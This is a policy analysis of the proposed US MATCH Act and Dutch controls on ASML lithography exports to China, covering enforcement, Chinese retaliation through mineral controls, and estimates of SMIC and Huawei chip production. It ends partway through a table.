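The Dutch list of controlled scanners was too short, but licensing worked where it applied. Chinese orders for two of the models that Dutch officials reviewed fell to zero. The main evidence against the Dutch approach is the surge in Chinese purchases of immersion scanners in 2023 and 2024, but much of that surge was in older models, such as the NXT:1980i, that officials did not yet review.

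The sponsors can reply that a short control list always leaves the next-best machine available, and that the Dutch extended their list only after Chinese fabs had stocked up. The 2024 extension covered two models that Washington already blocked for advanced Chinese fabs, so Techzine's *Dutch government ‘harmonizes’ ASML restrictions with US* described it as the same rules under a different regulator. But other Chinese fabs could buy the machines freely until the Dutch acted.

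The American record is better evidence against case-by-case judgment itself. For one toolmaker, the US Commerce Department approved five times as many applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates as it denied. Dutch officials may be stricter, but outsiders cannot compare the two countries' decisions because the Dutch government keeps its own confidential.

Licensing is also weak after delivery, when a fab can move a scanner from car chips to a 7 nm line. The Dutch government's safeguard is that the scanner will need licensed spare parts for as long as it runs. A fab that breaks its promise about how it will use the scanner risks being unable to repair its machines. The Netherlands would lose this leverage if it cut off all supplies. But the threat works only if the ministry finds out and is willing to act, and Sjoerdsma mentions no inspections of installed machines in answers to parliament.

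The European Commission is more confident. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, called the bloc's controls "effective" and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). He may well be right if leakage means exports that broke the rules, because the scanners that SMIC uses for 7 nm chips could have left Europe legally. The sponsors object to those legal exports.

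### Where ASML would draw the line

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has argued that most of the company's Chinese business has little to do with the technology that worries US officials. "A lot of the focus in China today is on mainstream semiconductors," he said in October 2024, and "this is very different from AI" (BNN Bloomberg, *ASML chief sees US pressure building for more China restrictions*, 2024). A month earlier, he told investors that existing restrictions were already slowing Chinese progress (Sterling, *ASML CEO*, 2024). On this view, governments should control the machines that matter most for making leading-edge chips, and the 2024 rules already did so.

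The claim about mainstream chips plausibly describes what most Chinese fabs make. It is less helpful for deciding which machines to control, because the same immersion scanner can make both mainstream and advanced chips, and a small part of a large fleet may be enough to produce a worrying number of AI processors. Fouquet distinguishes between uses, so somebody has to check how each Chinese buyer uses its machines.

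ASML also has a lot of money at stake. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14% to 15% and operating income by 16% to 17%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). ASML expects revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, so the lost revenue would be more than €6 billion. China provides only about 20% of ASML's revenue, so the estimate presumably includes lost sales of new machines as well as repairs. In the worst case, ASML might be unable to do business in China at all under the Act, as Sjoerdsma has warned, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). The April texts covered immersion scanners and spared existing foreign-owned fabs from the countrywide controls, but officials could later add the scanners that work in air, since Chinese companies make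 few of those either.

Fouquet, in turn, has charged that Washington's campaign had become more "economically motivated" over time. There is some support for this, since the sponsors openly say they want to end the disadvantage of American toolmakers. But the charge fits lithography badly, because ASML's scanners have no American rivals and a Chinese fab that cannot get them will probably buy fewer etching machines from the American company Lam Research. A commercial motive better explains the American pressure on Tokyo Electron.

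John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, objects to ASML's reported plan to begin shipping certain advanced lithography systems to China by the end of 2026. In a letter to the administration, summarized in the committee's *Moolenaar urges US engagement with the Netherlands to close export control loopholes*, he says the plan exploits "a crucial loophole". He also credits the ban on EUV with leaving China unable to make chips below 7 nm at scale and at least seven years behind the leading edge.

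Defenders of narrow controls can cite that passage. The control that Moolenaar ranks as by far the most important chokepoint covers only EUV machines, and the Netherlands enforces it by refusing licences under its ordinary law. If that control has done so much, the sponsors need to show what a ban on older scanners would add. They answer that SMIC already makes Huawei's AI processors without EUV, so a control on EUV alone cannot stop production.

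### The allegation that EUV technology reached China

In June 2026 American officials raised the possibility that EUV technology was in China despite the ban. Bloomberg reported on 19 June that the United States had told ASML of its concern. ASML denied shipping an EUV machine to China, according to Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*.

Hoogeveen asked the Dutch government whether it had known of the allegation beforehand, whether there was reason to believe it, and whether Washington had shared any evidence. Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, replied on 10 July that the authorities act when enforcement gives them cause, which was not currently the case. The minister would not discuss contacts with companies or other governments, including whether anyone had passed on information. Sjoerdsma agreed with Hoogeveen that the Netherlands should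 be open to signals from its partners, but should not let unproven allegations or foreign pressure steer its controls.

This answer is narrower than a denial, since it could mean either that investigators looked and found nothing or that they had received nothing to look into. ASML's statement is also limited. "EUV technology" could mean parts, documents or an engineer's knowledge, and a company can truthfully deny shipping a machine without knowing what others have obtained. Neither statement includes public evidence that settles the matter.

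Even if the allegation were true, it would be a poor argument for the MATCH Act's longer list. The Netherlands already blocks all exports of EUV scanners to China, so a leak would point to smuggling, theft or weak enforcement, and a ban on older machines would fix none of these. The allegation is more relevant to the question of who decides, because allies who leave licensing to The Hague must trust decisions and investigations that they cannot see. Sjoerdsma says the Netherlands and the United States regularly exchange information, but because those exchanges are secret, parliament and Congress cannot judge how well they work.

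### Why the Dutch object to American law even where they share its aim

Sjoerdsma told parliament that each country is responsible for its own export control law and that the Netherlands opposes laws that one country applies to conduct in another. A foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Šefčovič, speaking for the Commission, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed" (The Straits Times, *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*).

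Even if banning every immersion scanner were the right policy, the Dutch would still have reasons to want the ban in their own law. A Dutch minister who refuses ASML a licence has to defend the decision in the Dutch parliament and weigh the jobs that would be lost, while an American official answers to Washington, where those jobs matter less.

A government can trade away the rules it makes. Washington suspended its Affiliates Rule as part of a truce with Beijing, and if it controlled ASML's licences, it could tighten or relax them in the next round of trade talks. The Netherlands would bear the cost of a security measure with no say in whether it lasted. Sjoerdsma's warning that broad measures could make trade and investment less predictable fits this concern.

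China has issued a decree against foreign laws that it considers unlawfully extraterritorial. Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament in June that the decree allows countermeasures that may themselves reach beyond China's borders, and that Beijing has announced a list of foreign organisations and people who help to carry out such laws. ASML could therefore have to choose between an American penalty and a Chinese one. A Dutch control on goods leaving the Netherlands is not extraterritorial, so it falls outside the decree's stated target, although Beijing could still retaliate in other ways.

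These arguments concern who may make the rule, so evidence about Chinese chip production cannot refute them. Their weak point is that one country's decision can undo another's. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, told Congress that allies could not be allowed to "undermine US export controls by backfilling" (van Gerven, 2025, *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*). If a Dutch scanner helps China to arm itself, much of the danger falls on the United States and its Asian allies, which have no vote on Dutch policy. If the United States decides instead, the Netherlands bears a large share of the cost.

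The Dutch government is responding to backfilling by trying to agree common rules with as many countries as possible. Sjoerdsma told parliament that talks in multilateral export control groups help create a shared standard of assessment and a level playing field for companies. The main group is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary arrangement with 42 members. It replaced a Cold War body through which Western allies denied technology to the Soviet bloc, and CEPA's *The MATCH Act and Multilateral Cooperation* points out that it dates from a time when conditions favoured cooperation under American leadership. Those conditions no longer exist, and because the group decides by consensus, Russia can block its decisions as a member.

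Smaller groups act faster than larger ones but can still take years. The EU took 26 months to copy the Dutch control on newer immersion scanners into its common list, and it has not copied the one on older scanners. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten has called the MATCH Act unnecessary because rules and agreements already exist, according to UA.News' *Премьер Нидерландов назвал законопроект США о чипах крайне неосторожным*. The bill's sponsors see the gaps in those agreements as the reason for it.

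There is also evidence that the Dutch have not decided entirely freely until now. IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* attributes the Dutch controls of 2023 to American pressure and says Washington brought its support for Ukraine into the talks. It adds that the Netherlands could expect little help from the larger EU states, which cared more about their car industries. In June 2026 Sjoerdsma told Bloomberg that keeping sensitive technology out of the wrong hands "must happen on a voluntary basis" (The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*). By that standard the earlier controls were already a compromise. Still, the Dutch chose their own wording in 2023 and left out a presumption of denial and any control on repair work, which they could not have done if Washington had applied its own rules.

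### The charge of inconsistency

Sjoerdsma also complains that the United States lets very advanced AI chips go to China while asking its allies to restrict more, according to *ASML Aktie* (2026), a German investors' article. If the aim of the controls is to limit China's computing power, it is hard for the United States to explain why it allows sales of these chips but an ally must block sales of older scanners. A finished AI chip adds computing power as soon as a data centre installs it, while an older scanner does so only if a fab uses it to make advanced chips, and only after months of production.

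The Trump administration had licensed Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to sell China its H200 processor. In 2025 the White House also backed Nvidia's lobbying against the Gain AI Act, a bill to give American companies priority over Chinese buyers for AI chips. A reader commented on ChinaTalk that the administration had not substantively updated its chip controls since December 2024 and had spent a year arguing over whether to sell AI chips to China at all.

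Supporters of the MATCH Act can fairly reply that Congress and the White House want different things, and that a sponsor who opposed Nvidia's H200 sales to China can consistently oppose ASML's sales there. The negotiators cleared the Act for the defence bill together with two bills on AI chips, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three, summed up the first two aims as "Don't send chips to China, don't send equipment to make those chips to China". Nvidia has also stopped selling the H200 in China, as Eastland reports.

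There is also a case for controlling machines more strictly than chips. A scanner can print new chips for many years and helps China do without foreign suppliers, whereas an imported processor ages and has to be replaced. But this does not explain selling advanced processors to a country whose military use of AI is the main reason for the controls.

The chip trade also continues. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to the region in the three months to October 2026. ASML's system sales to China in the third quarter were about €1.9 billion, or 23% of its €8.4 billion total. If Congress passes all three bills, the Dutch accusation will be much weaker against the law itself, but it will still apply to the administration, which would decide on licences for both Nvidia and ASML.

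## The case against denying China the machines

The Dutch mainly want to decide for themselves which machines to control. Other critics would oppose a wide ban even if every ally agreed to it, because they expect it to strengthen the Chinese industry it is meant to hold back. The Economist took this view of the MATCH Act in a December 2026 article that the Hindustan Times reprinted.

Few of these critics would sell China everything. Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich call the ban on EUV scanners "a prime example of the power of export controls" in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a 2024 report for the Washington think tank CSIS. They object to controls on machines that China can buy elsewhere or will soon build. Two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded their report. Benson and Linafelter go furthest, urging Washington in CSIS's *New Momentum,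 Old Problems* to "redouble efforts to export critical technology to China".

Opponents of a ban argue that Chinese fabs prefer proven foreign machines, which leaves Chinese toolmakers short of customers. A ban would give those toolmakers customers and cut the sales that fund research at ASML, Lam and their peers. It would also leave the world short of older chips for cars and electronics. Opponents expect China to catch up sooner as a result, so they think a ban would do a lot of harm for little delay. Chinese fabs' purchases before the controls can be checked, but what they would buy under a ban and how long it would delay China are forecasts.

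### Customers for Chinese toolmakers

The buying record supports the critics. Beijing began its largest effort to build up the industry in 2014, but Chinese suppliers still had only 10% to 15% of their home market for chipmaking machines before the controls. In CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell blame weak demand from customers. According to Benson and Linafelter, Beijing introduced a rule in December 2025 that fabs must buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers, which suggests that fabs would not choose to buy that much themselves.

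But the rule also weakens the critics' next claim that a ban would give Chinese toolmakers a guaranteed market, because Beijing can guarantee one by decree whatever Washington does. Beijing cannot yet do this for scanners, since Chinese-made scanners meet only about 1% of the country's needs.

The chief objection to this case is that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls. Gregory Allen sets out the record in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024). A national plan called for it in 2006. The 2015 roadmap set targets for Chinese suppliers to provide half of the equipment for 90 to 32 nm chips by 2020 and 30% for 20 to 14 nm chips by 2025. Washington began the present era of chip controls only in April 2018, when it cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast before and after the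 controls, though slightly more slowly after 2021. China also came to dominate production of solar cells and the machines that make them, although Washington never controlled those machines.

Allen concedes that the ZTE case frightened Chinese companies. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its production, which occupied more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. No significant American control applied to YMTC at the time, so it was acting on fear of future ones. That supports the critics' view that controls change what Chinese fabs want to buy. Shivakumar and his co-authors say that by doing so the controls succeeded where decades of Chinese industrial policy had failed. They report that Chinese toolmakers' share of the home market rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Bernstein's estimate is lower, at just over a quarter in 2026.

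The YMTC case is weaker evidence against a new ban. If Chinese fabs avoid foreign machines because they fear future controls, they would still have that fear if Congress dropped the MATCH Act. Allen thinks that by 2022 Beijing and its toolmakers were already absorbing nearly as much investment as they could use. The later controls also hurt the toolmakers, which can no longer legally buy American parts or expertise. Industry sources that Allen cites say foreign suppliers even did contract research on advanced processes for Chinese clients before October 2022.

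### Research budgets

Sales to China help pay for research at the leading chip toolmakers. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron get an even larger share of their revenue from China than ASML does. Any estimate of how much research the companies would cut without this money is a forecast.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, estimated a similar loss for companies that make chips rather than machines in *Decoupling Risks* (2025). In its most extreme scenario, American chipmakers lose every Chinese customer. Their revenue falls by $77 billion in the first year, and they cut research spending by about $14 billion, or roughly a quarter. ITIF assumes that research falls in proportion to sales, so it multiplies the lost revenue by 17.7%, the share that the industry spent on research in 2024. In a milder scenario, Washington bars sales only to listed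 companies, and chipmakers lose $7.7 billion in revenue and cut research by about $1 billion.

In the extreme scenario, Chinese chipmakers pick up only about $9 billion of the $77 billion. South Korean, European, Taiwanese, Japanese and other companies take the rest, because ITIF assumes that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule to stop them. Reinsch and colleagues similarly describe Chinese fabs replacing American tools with Japanese, Israeli or Korean ones. They mainly object that Washington acts alone, and they recommend that it offer allies incentives to adopt common controls. The MATCH Act would stop allied companies from taking the business, but through pressure rather than incentives. Chinese fabs could then buy only from Chinese suppliers, so American companies would lose fewer sales to allied companies such as Tokyo Electron and more to Chinese ones such as NAURA.

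Research spending has not fallen so far. Schumacher's CSIS paper *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared 30 leading chip and equipment companies and found that those affected by the October 2022 controls raised research spending by 68% over the next two years, against 27% at unaffected companies. The most likely reason is that the affected companies sell to the booming AI market. The controls may still have done some harm, but the boom outweighed it.

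Statements by Dassen, ASML's finance chief, support both sides. In July 2024 he told analysts that ASML forecasts its sales from worldwide demand for wafers, and that it does not matter which country makes them. That seems to conflict with his 2026 warning that ASML would lose revenue under a ban on servicing. The two statements could both be true if orders for new machines move to other countries over several years while servicing revenue disappears at once. The 2024 view also assumes that all the world's leading fabs buy from ASML, which would no longer hold if China built a successful scanner.

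### Older chips for cars and electronics

Critics also warn of shortages in products that have little to do with AI. China makes most of the world's 28 nm chips, and its fabs could not expand that production without new immersion scanners. Older memory chips need the same machines, and memory is already scarce. Benson and Linafelter report that memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 as data centres bought up supply. They also note that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC depend heavily on ASML's equipment. The industry is counting on new Chinese output to bring prices down.

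A chip shortage can spread quickly, as it did with Nexperia, a Dutch-based maker of older chips. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of the company, partly because of American pressure connected with the Affiliates Rule. China retaliated against Nexperia, and the disruption halted work at Honda plants in Mexico.

China makes a large share of 28 nm chips, but there are reasons to doubt that a ban on new machines would soon cause a shortage. Existing production would continue, and Chinese fabs have bought machines far ahead of their needs. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition machines, both said that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb their purchases. Chinese capacity for older chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, according to Shivakumar and colleagues. Fear of the resulting glut has discouraged other chipmakers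 from investing in older chips, so a ban might bring some of them back, though new fabs would take years to build.

The risk is greater for fabs that the MATCH Act would list. The April texts list all of SMIC's fabs, so the tighter controls on equipment and servicing would cover its 28 nm lines as well as its 7 nm ones. If American officials refused the licences, current output could fall too. The Act's supporters can also cite the Nexperia case, in which the shortage followed Chinese retaliation. If the world relied even more on Chinese fabs for car chips, Beijing would have more to withhold.

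### How much time a ban would buy

The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China* reports that Dassen said in October 2026 that limiting immersion scanners "might slow down China, but it's not going to stop" it. The MATCH Act's sponsors need only a delay long enough to matter, but nobody can tell in advance whether the ban would produce one.

The Economist suggests that a ban on older scanners would add little, because Chinese chipmakers may have reached the limit of what they can do with immersion scanners. "They are not able to shrink any more," says David Dai of Bernstein. But a fab that cannot shrink its chips can still use more scanners to make more of them.

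Second, a ban on servicing could teach Chinese engineers how the machines work. Lithos Graphein, the pseudonym of a lithography veteran, thinks ASML's machines in China would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make scanners. Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. Moolenaar replies that Beijing will use the machines to build its own industry anyway "and ultimately push ASML and others out of the market", according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

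Allen illustrates the same reply with nuclear submarines. If Washington sold its best ones to China, the sales would fund American research and take customers from Chinese shipyards, but China would copy the submarines and keep subsidising the shipyards. Allen admits the analogy is extreme. It also fits scanners imperfectly, because submarines have only a military use, while most scanners in China make ordinary chips.

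The effect of the ban on EUV scanners is the hardest evidence for the critics to explain. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) credits the ban with holding Huawei's chip output to a fraction of the American-led industry's. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, adds that it forced China into years of expensive reverse engineering. Denial has therefore delayed China at least once. Reinsch and colleagues accept this because China cannot get EUV scanners elsewhere or develop them quickly, and because the machines are specific to advanced chips. Immersion scanners are nearly as hard to get or copy, but fabs also need them for ordinary chips. The critics' case is much stronger for etching and deposition machines, where Chinese suppliers are already competitive.

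### Out-building China instead

The critics would rather the US put its effort into staying ahead. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, describes the MATCH Act as a backward-looking attempt to obstruct China instead of "running faster and breaking new ground". According to Asia Times, ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, argues that companies need the largest possible market to cover the high fixed costs of chipmaking. On this reasoning, export controls undercut the CHIPS Act by shrinking the market for the companies it subsidises. Benson and Linafelter add that selling to China preserves the leverage the House Select Committee also fears losing.

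Subsidy alone has a mixed record in China. Beijing has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into chips since 2014, nearly three times the CHIPS Act's $52.7 billion. It aimed for China to make 70% of the chips it uses by 2025, but the share reached about 30%. Washington can also combine subsidies with export controls, as it did in 2022, when it passed the CHIPS Act and tightened its controls within three months of each other. Choosing between them makes sense only if the controls harm the subsidised companies more than they harm China. Selling China the machines would preserve leverage only while China still needed them, and Beijing has been trying to end its need for foreign machines since 2006.

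### Beijing's objection

The Chinese government objects to the controls whether or not they work. Three days after the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act in April 2026, China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, said China opposes "overstretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls". It warned that the bills would severely undermine the international trade order and destabilise the world's chip supply chains. In November a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called American restrictions "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to the state-run Global Times. Long-arm jurisdiction means applying one country's law to conduct in another.

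Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, says in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) that Washington dictates how sovereign states regulate business when it requires other countries to rewrite their rules. The Dutch government says much the same, so the argument does not depend on sympathy for Beijing.

The charge that Washington misuses national security as a justification is harder to assess. In its April statement, the ministry does not name a trade rule that the Act would break or address the Chinese military's purchases of AI. China also restricts exports on security grounds, and its new decree against foreign laws may apply to companies abroad. Both governments thus accept that security can justify export controls but disagree about how far the controls may go.

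### China's controls on minerals

China's strongest countermeasure is its control of minerals that chipmakers and arms makers need. It produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

Beijing built up its mineral export controls in stages, as Diario Libre's *China suspende hasta enero los controles a la exportación de minerales estratégicos* (2026) and The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describe. It imposed the December 2024 measures in response to that month's American chip rules, and the first rare earth controls in April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs.

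| Introduced | Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023, later extended | Licences for exports of gallium and germanium, then some graphite and antimony products | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on dual-use exports to American military users or for military purposes | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, with stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
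| October 2025 | Wider controls on rare earths, and new ones on some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, told VOA in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China had paused restrictions aimed at the United States without dismantling its licensing regime. China's mineral controls have already helped to make Washington back down once, in the 2025 trade war. But they also risk pushing buyers towards alternatives, as Western critics say chip controls do to China. American officials now urge other large economies to find suppliers outside China.

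Beijing has promised "necessary measures" if the MATCH Act becomes law but has not said what they would be. In April 2026 it issued regulations that combine its export controls and anti-sanctions powers in one framework. In November it threatened countermeasures against new American rules on Chinese access to AI chips through overseas data centres. If Congress passes the Act in December, Beijing could retaliate without a new measure by letting the suspensions run out in January.

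## How many advanced chips can China make with the machines it has?

Both sides of the argument over export controls often confuse three measures of Chinese chip production: the node SMIC can reach, the number of wafers it can process, and the share of chips on each wafer that work. A fab can print very fine features on a few wafers a month, or process many wafers and scrap most of the chips. An AI processor also needs fast memory, which other companies make.

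### SMIC's newest node

SMIC has published no roadmap for its most advanced processes, so outsiders learn about them by taking apart Huawei's phones. In December 2025 TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* identified a third generation of SMIC's 7 nm process, called N+3, in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, compared N+3 with TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some EUV. At SemiAnalysis's teardown laboratory, they cut thin slices in two directions through the Kirin 9030 and the Helio G99, a cheap phone chip made on N6, and photographed the slices with an electron microscope.

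The density comparison is based on measurements of two common circuits, a simple logic gate weighted at 60% and a flip-flop (which stores one bit) weighted at 40%. By this measure, SMIC's process has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre and TSMC's has 107.7 million. SMIC has therefore matched the density of a TSMC process that used EUV, without using EUV itself.

This required a more difficult manufacturing process. SMIC's finest wiring has a pitch of 32.5 nm, which takes quadruple patterning, while the 40 nm pitch on N6 needs only double patterning. SMIC also saves space by putting the contact for each transistor's gate directly above the transistor, which N6 does not do. The 32.5 nm pitch is tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's latest 18A processors, but it applies to a single layer of short wires. Over a whole circuit, N+3 is 38% less dense than the densest version of 18A.

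| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 107.7 | Ahmad and Wagner's measurement |
| SMIC N+3 | 113.4 | Ahmad and Wagner's measurement |
| SMIC N+4 | 137.8, about the same as TSMC's 5 nm process | Ahmad and Wagner's projection |
| SMIC N+5 | 163.6 | Ahmad and Wagner's projection |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | Epoch AI |

Two teardowns of the Kirin 9030, which observers had speculated might be a 5 nm chip, found that SMIC is a little past 7 nm and well short of 5 nm. I see no reason to doubt this. TechInsights found SMIC's N+3 process "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, and on Ahmad and Wagner's scale it is about 18% less dense than TSMC's. The measurements come from a few cuts, so the comparisons are more reliable than the absolute values.

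A node affects power efficiency as well as density. Huawei's fastest processor core in the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core performs 20% better on a standard test of integer arithmetic and draws 1 watt. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the gap to both SMIC's process and Huawei's core designs.

SMIC can probably make denser chips with the scanners it has. Ahmad and Wagner think a future N+4 process could match TSMC's 5 nm density if SMIC used quadruple patterning on more layers and squeezed the transistors closer together. Each step looks feasible alone, but together they would make N+4 harder than N+3 was. The research group Epoch AI likewise expects SMIC to stay at the equivalent of 5 nm or worse until at least the end of the decade, by which time TSMC plans to be making 1.4 nm chips.

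According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is also licensing its N+2 process and the next generation, N+3, to Hua Hong on the government's instructions. Controls that name SMIC's fabs become less effective once another company can run the same processes.

### Stacked logic in the Kirin 9050

In September 2026 Huawei introduced the Kirin 9050 Pro in a folding phone. Its density rose from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, by Huawei's count, without the usual shrinking of features, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). In a technique it calls LogicFolding, Huawei splits some of the circuits between two layers of silicon and bonds them together. Signals that used to cross the chip can instead travel the short distance between layers, which lets the chip run faster. A Huawei executive has since said the chip is in mass production, according to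 Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*.

Huawei's figure of 238 million can't be compared with the densities in the table. Huawei puts the density of its 2025 phone chip at 155 million, but Ahmad and Wagner measured 113.4 million, so Huawei's way of counting produces higher numbers. Scaling the 238 million down by the same ratio gives about 174 million. For the new figure, Huawei also counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. By the same method, a 2026 AI processor from the American company AMD, which stacks one die (a single piece of silicon) on another, would reach about 460 million.

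Stacking fits more transistors into a phone, but the second layer takes up wafer area too, so SMIC gets no more transistors from each wafer. It may get fewer, because a stack fails if either layer is faulty. Assuming a 70% yield for each layer of a 137 mm² phone chip, Epoch AI calculates that about half of two-layer stacks would work. With the same rate of defects, about 1% of stacks made from 800 mm² AI dies would work. Huawei does not plan to stack logic in its Ascend AI processors until 2030, so for now stacking has little effect on how many of them China can make.

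### How many wafers

Estimates of China's capacity at 7 nm and better differ by more than a factor of two. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a February 2026 Nikkei report that Chinese fabs were processing fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at these nodes. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), estimate SMIC's capacity alone at 45,000 a month by the end of 2025, and forecast 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. UBS estimates 30,000 to 50,000 for 2025, but Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* interprets this as including 22 and 28 nm lines, which would leave far fewer at 7 nm.

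Some of the disagreement probably comes from comparing output with capacity. Nikkei's sources described wafers that fabs were starting, while Patel and colleagues modelled what SMIC's lines could process. A fab can own scanners that it cannot use. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that the company had bought some key machines early but might not be able to form production lines with them in 2026 because it lacked the supporting equipment.

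The targets are much higher. Nikkei's sources said China wants 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years and a further 500,000 by 2030. The Standard's *News of SMIC's bid to double 7 nm chip production* cites a 2025 Financial Times report that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026. Hua Hong was expected to add several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. TSMC processes about 1.3 million wafers a month across old and new nodes.

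### How many chips work

The Hindustan Times reports a yield of about 40%, against a usual 80%. The Financial Times gave the same figure in February 2025 for the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI processor that year, so the 40% may be an old estimate that people are still repeating. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, add that Huawei was aiming for 60%, which they describe as closer to the industry standard, so the benchmark could be 60% or 80%.

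A yield also means little without the size of the chip. If defects land at random, a common approximation for the share of dies with none is

$$Y = e^{-A D}$$

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. A process that yields 80% on a phone chip of 140 mm² would yield only about 35% on a 910C die, which measures roughly 665 mm². Comparing 40% with 80% is fair only if both describe dies of about the same size. Designers can also rescue some faulty dies by switching off the damaged part, which the formula ignores.

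Huawei's latest design, the Ascend 950, joins two dies of about 400 mm², while its predecessor, the 910C, joins two of about 665 mm². If the 910C's dies yielded 40%, the smaller dies would yield about 58% at the same defect rate. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably switched to smaller dies to improve yield.

SMIC made the 910C on N+2, but Epoch AI expects the 950 to come from the newer N+3, which may have more defects. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicted that N+3 would have low yields for data-centre AI chips, which are much larger than phone chips, and did not consider it a viable way to make them. Two months later, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) examined combining smaller dies with advanced packaging to get round this problem, as Huawei has done.

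### From one wafer to finished processors

The number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer is approximately

$$N = \frac{\pi (d/2)^2}{S} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2S}}$$

where d is the diameter of the wafer and S is the area of the die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die. The second subtracts the dies that the edge cuts off.

For the Ascend 950, d is 300 mm and S is 400 mm². The first term comes to about 177 and the second to about 33, which leaves 143 whole dies. At a 40% yield, 57 of them work. Each processor needs two, so the wafer has enough for 28. The packaging plant then joins the dies to each other and to the memory, and some processors fail at that stage. If 80% survive, as Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascends, the wafer produces about 23 finished processors.

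| One wafer of Ascend 950 dies | 40% yield | 58% yield | 80% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dies | 143 | 143 | 143 |
| Working dies | 57 | 82 | 114 |
| Pairs of working dies | 28 | 41 | 57 |
| Finished processors, if 80% survive packaging | 23 | 33 | 46 |

For the older 910C, with its larger dies, only 80 fit on a wafer, and a 40% yield leads to about 13 finished processors.

Even at the low yield, SMIC could make enough dies for about 5.5 million finished Ascend 950 processors a year if it devoted 20,000 wafers a month to them. With 45,000 wafers a month, it could make enough for more than 12 million. Huawei is making far fewer, so either SMIC is using its lines for something else or Huawei is short of another component.

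### How many Ascends Huawei makes

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for 2025. Patel and colleagues think the US government's assessment of no more than 200,000 for 2025 was far too low.

These numbers are not good evidence of what SMIC can make, because TSMC made many of the dies. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC dies through an intermediary, in breach of American export controls. By Patel and colleagues' shipment figures, the Ascend chips shipped in 2024 and 2025 contained roughly 2 million dies, so TSMC could in principle have made all of them. Huawei's stock of TSMC dies was due to run out around the middle of 2026, making that the first year in which Ascend output depends mainly on Chinese fabs.

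Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million, in line with a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship. It builds the total from the memory available for each model:

| Model | Estimated output in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
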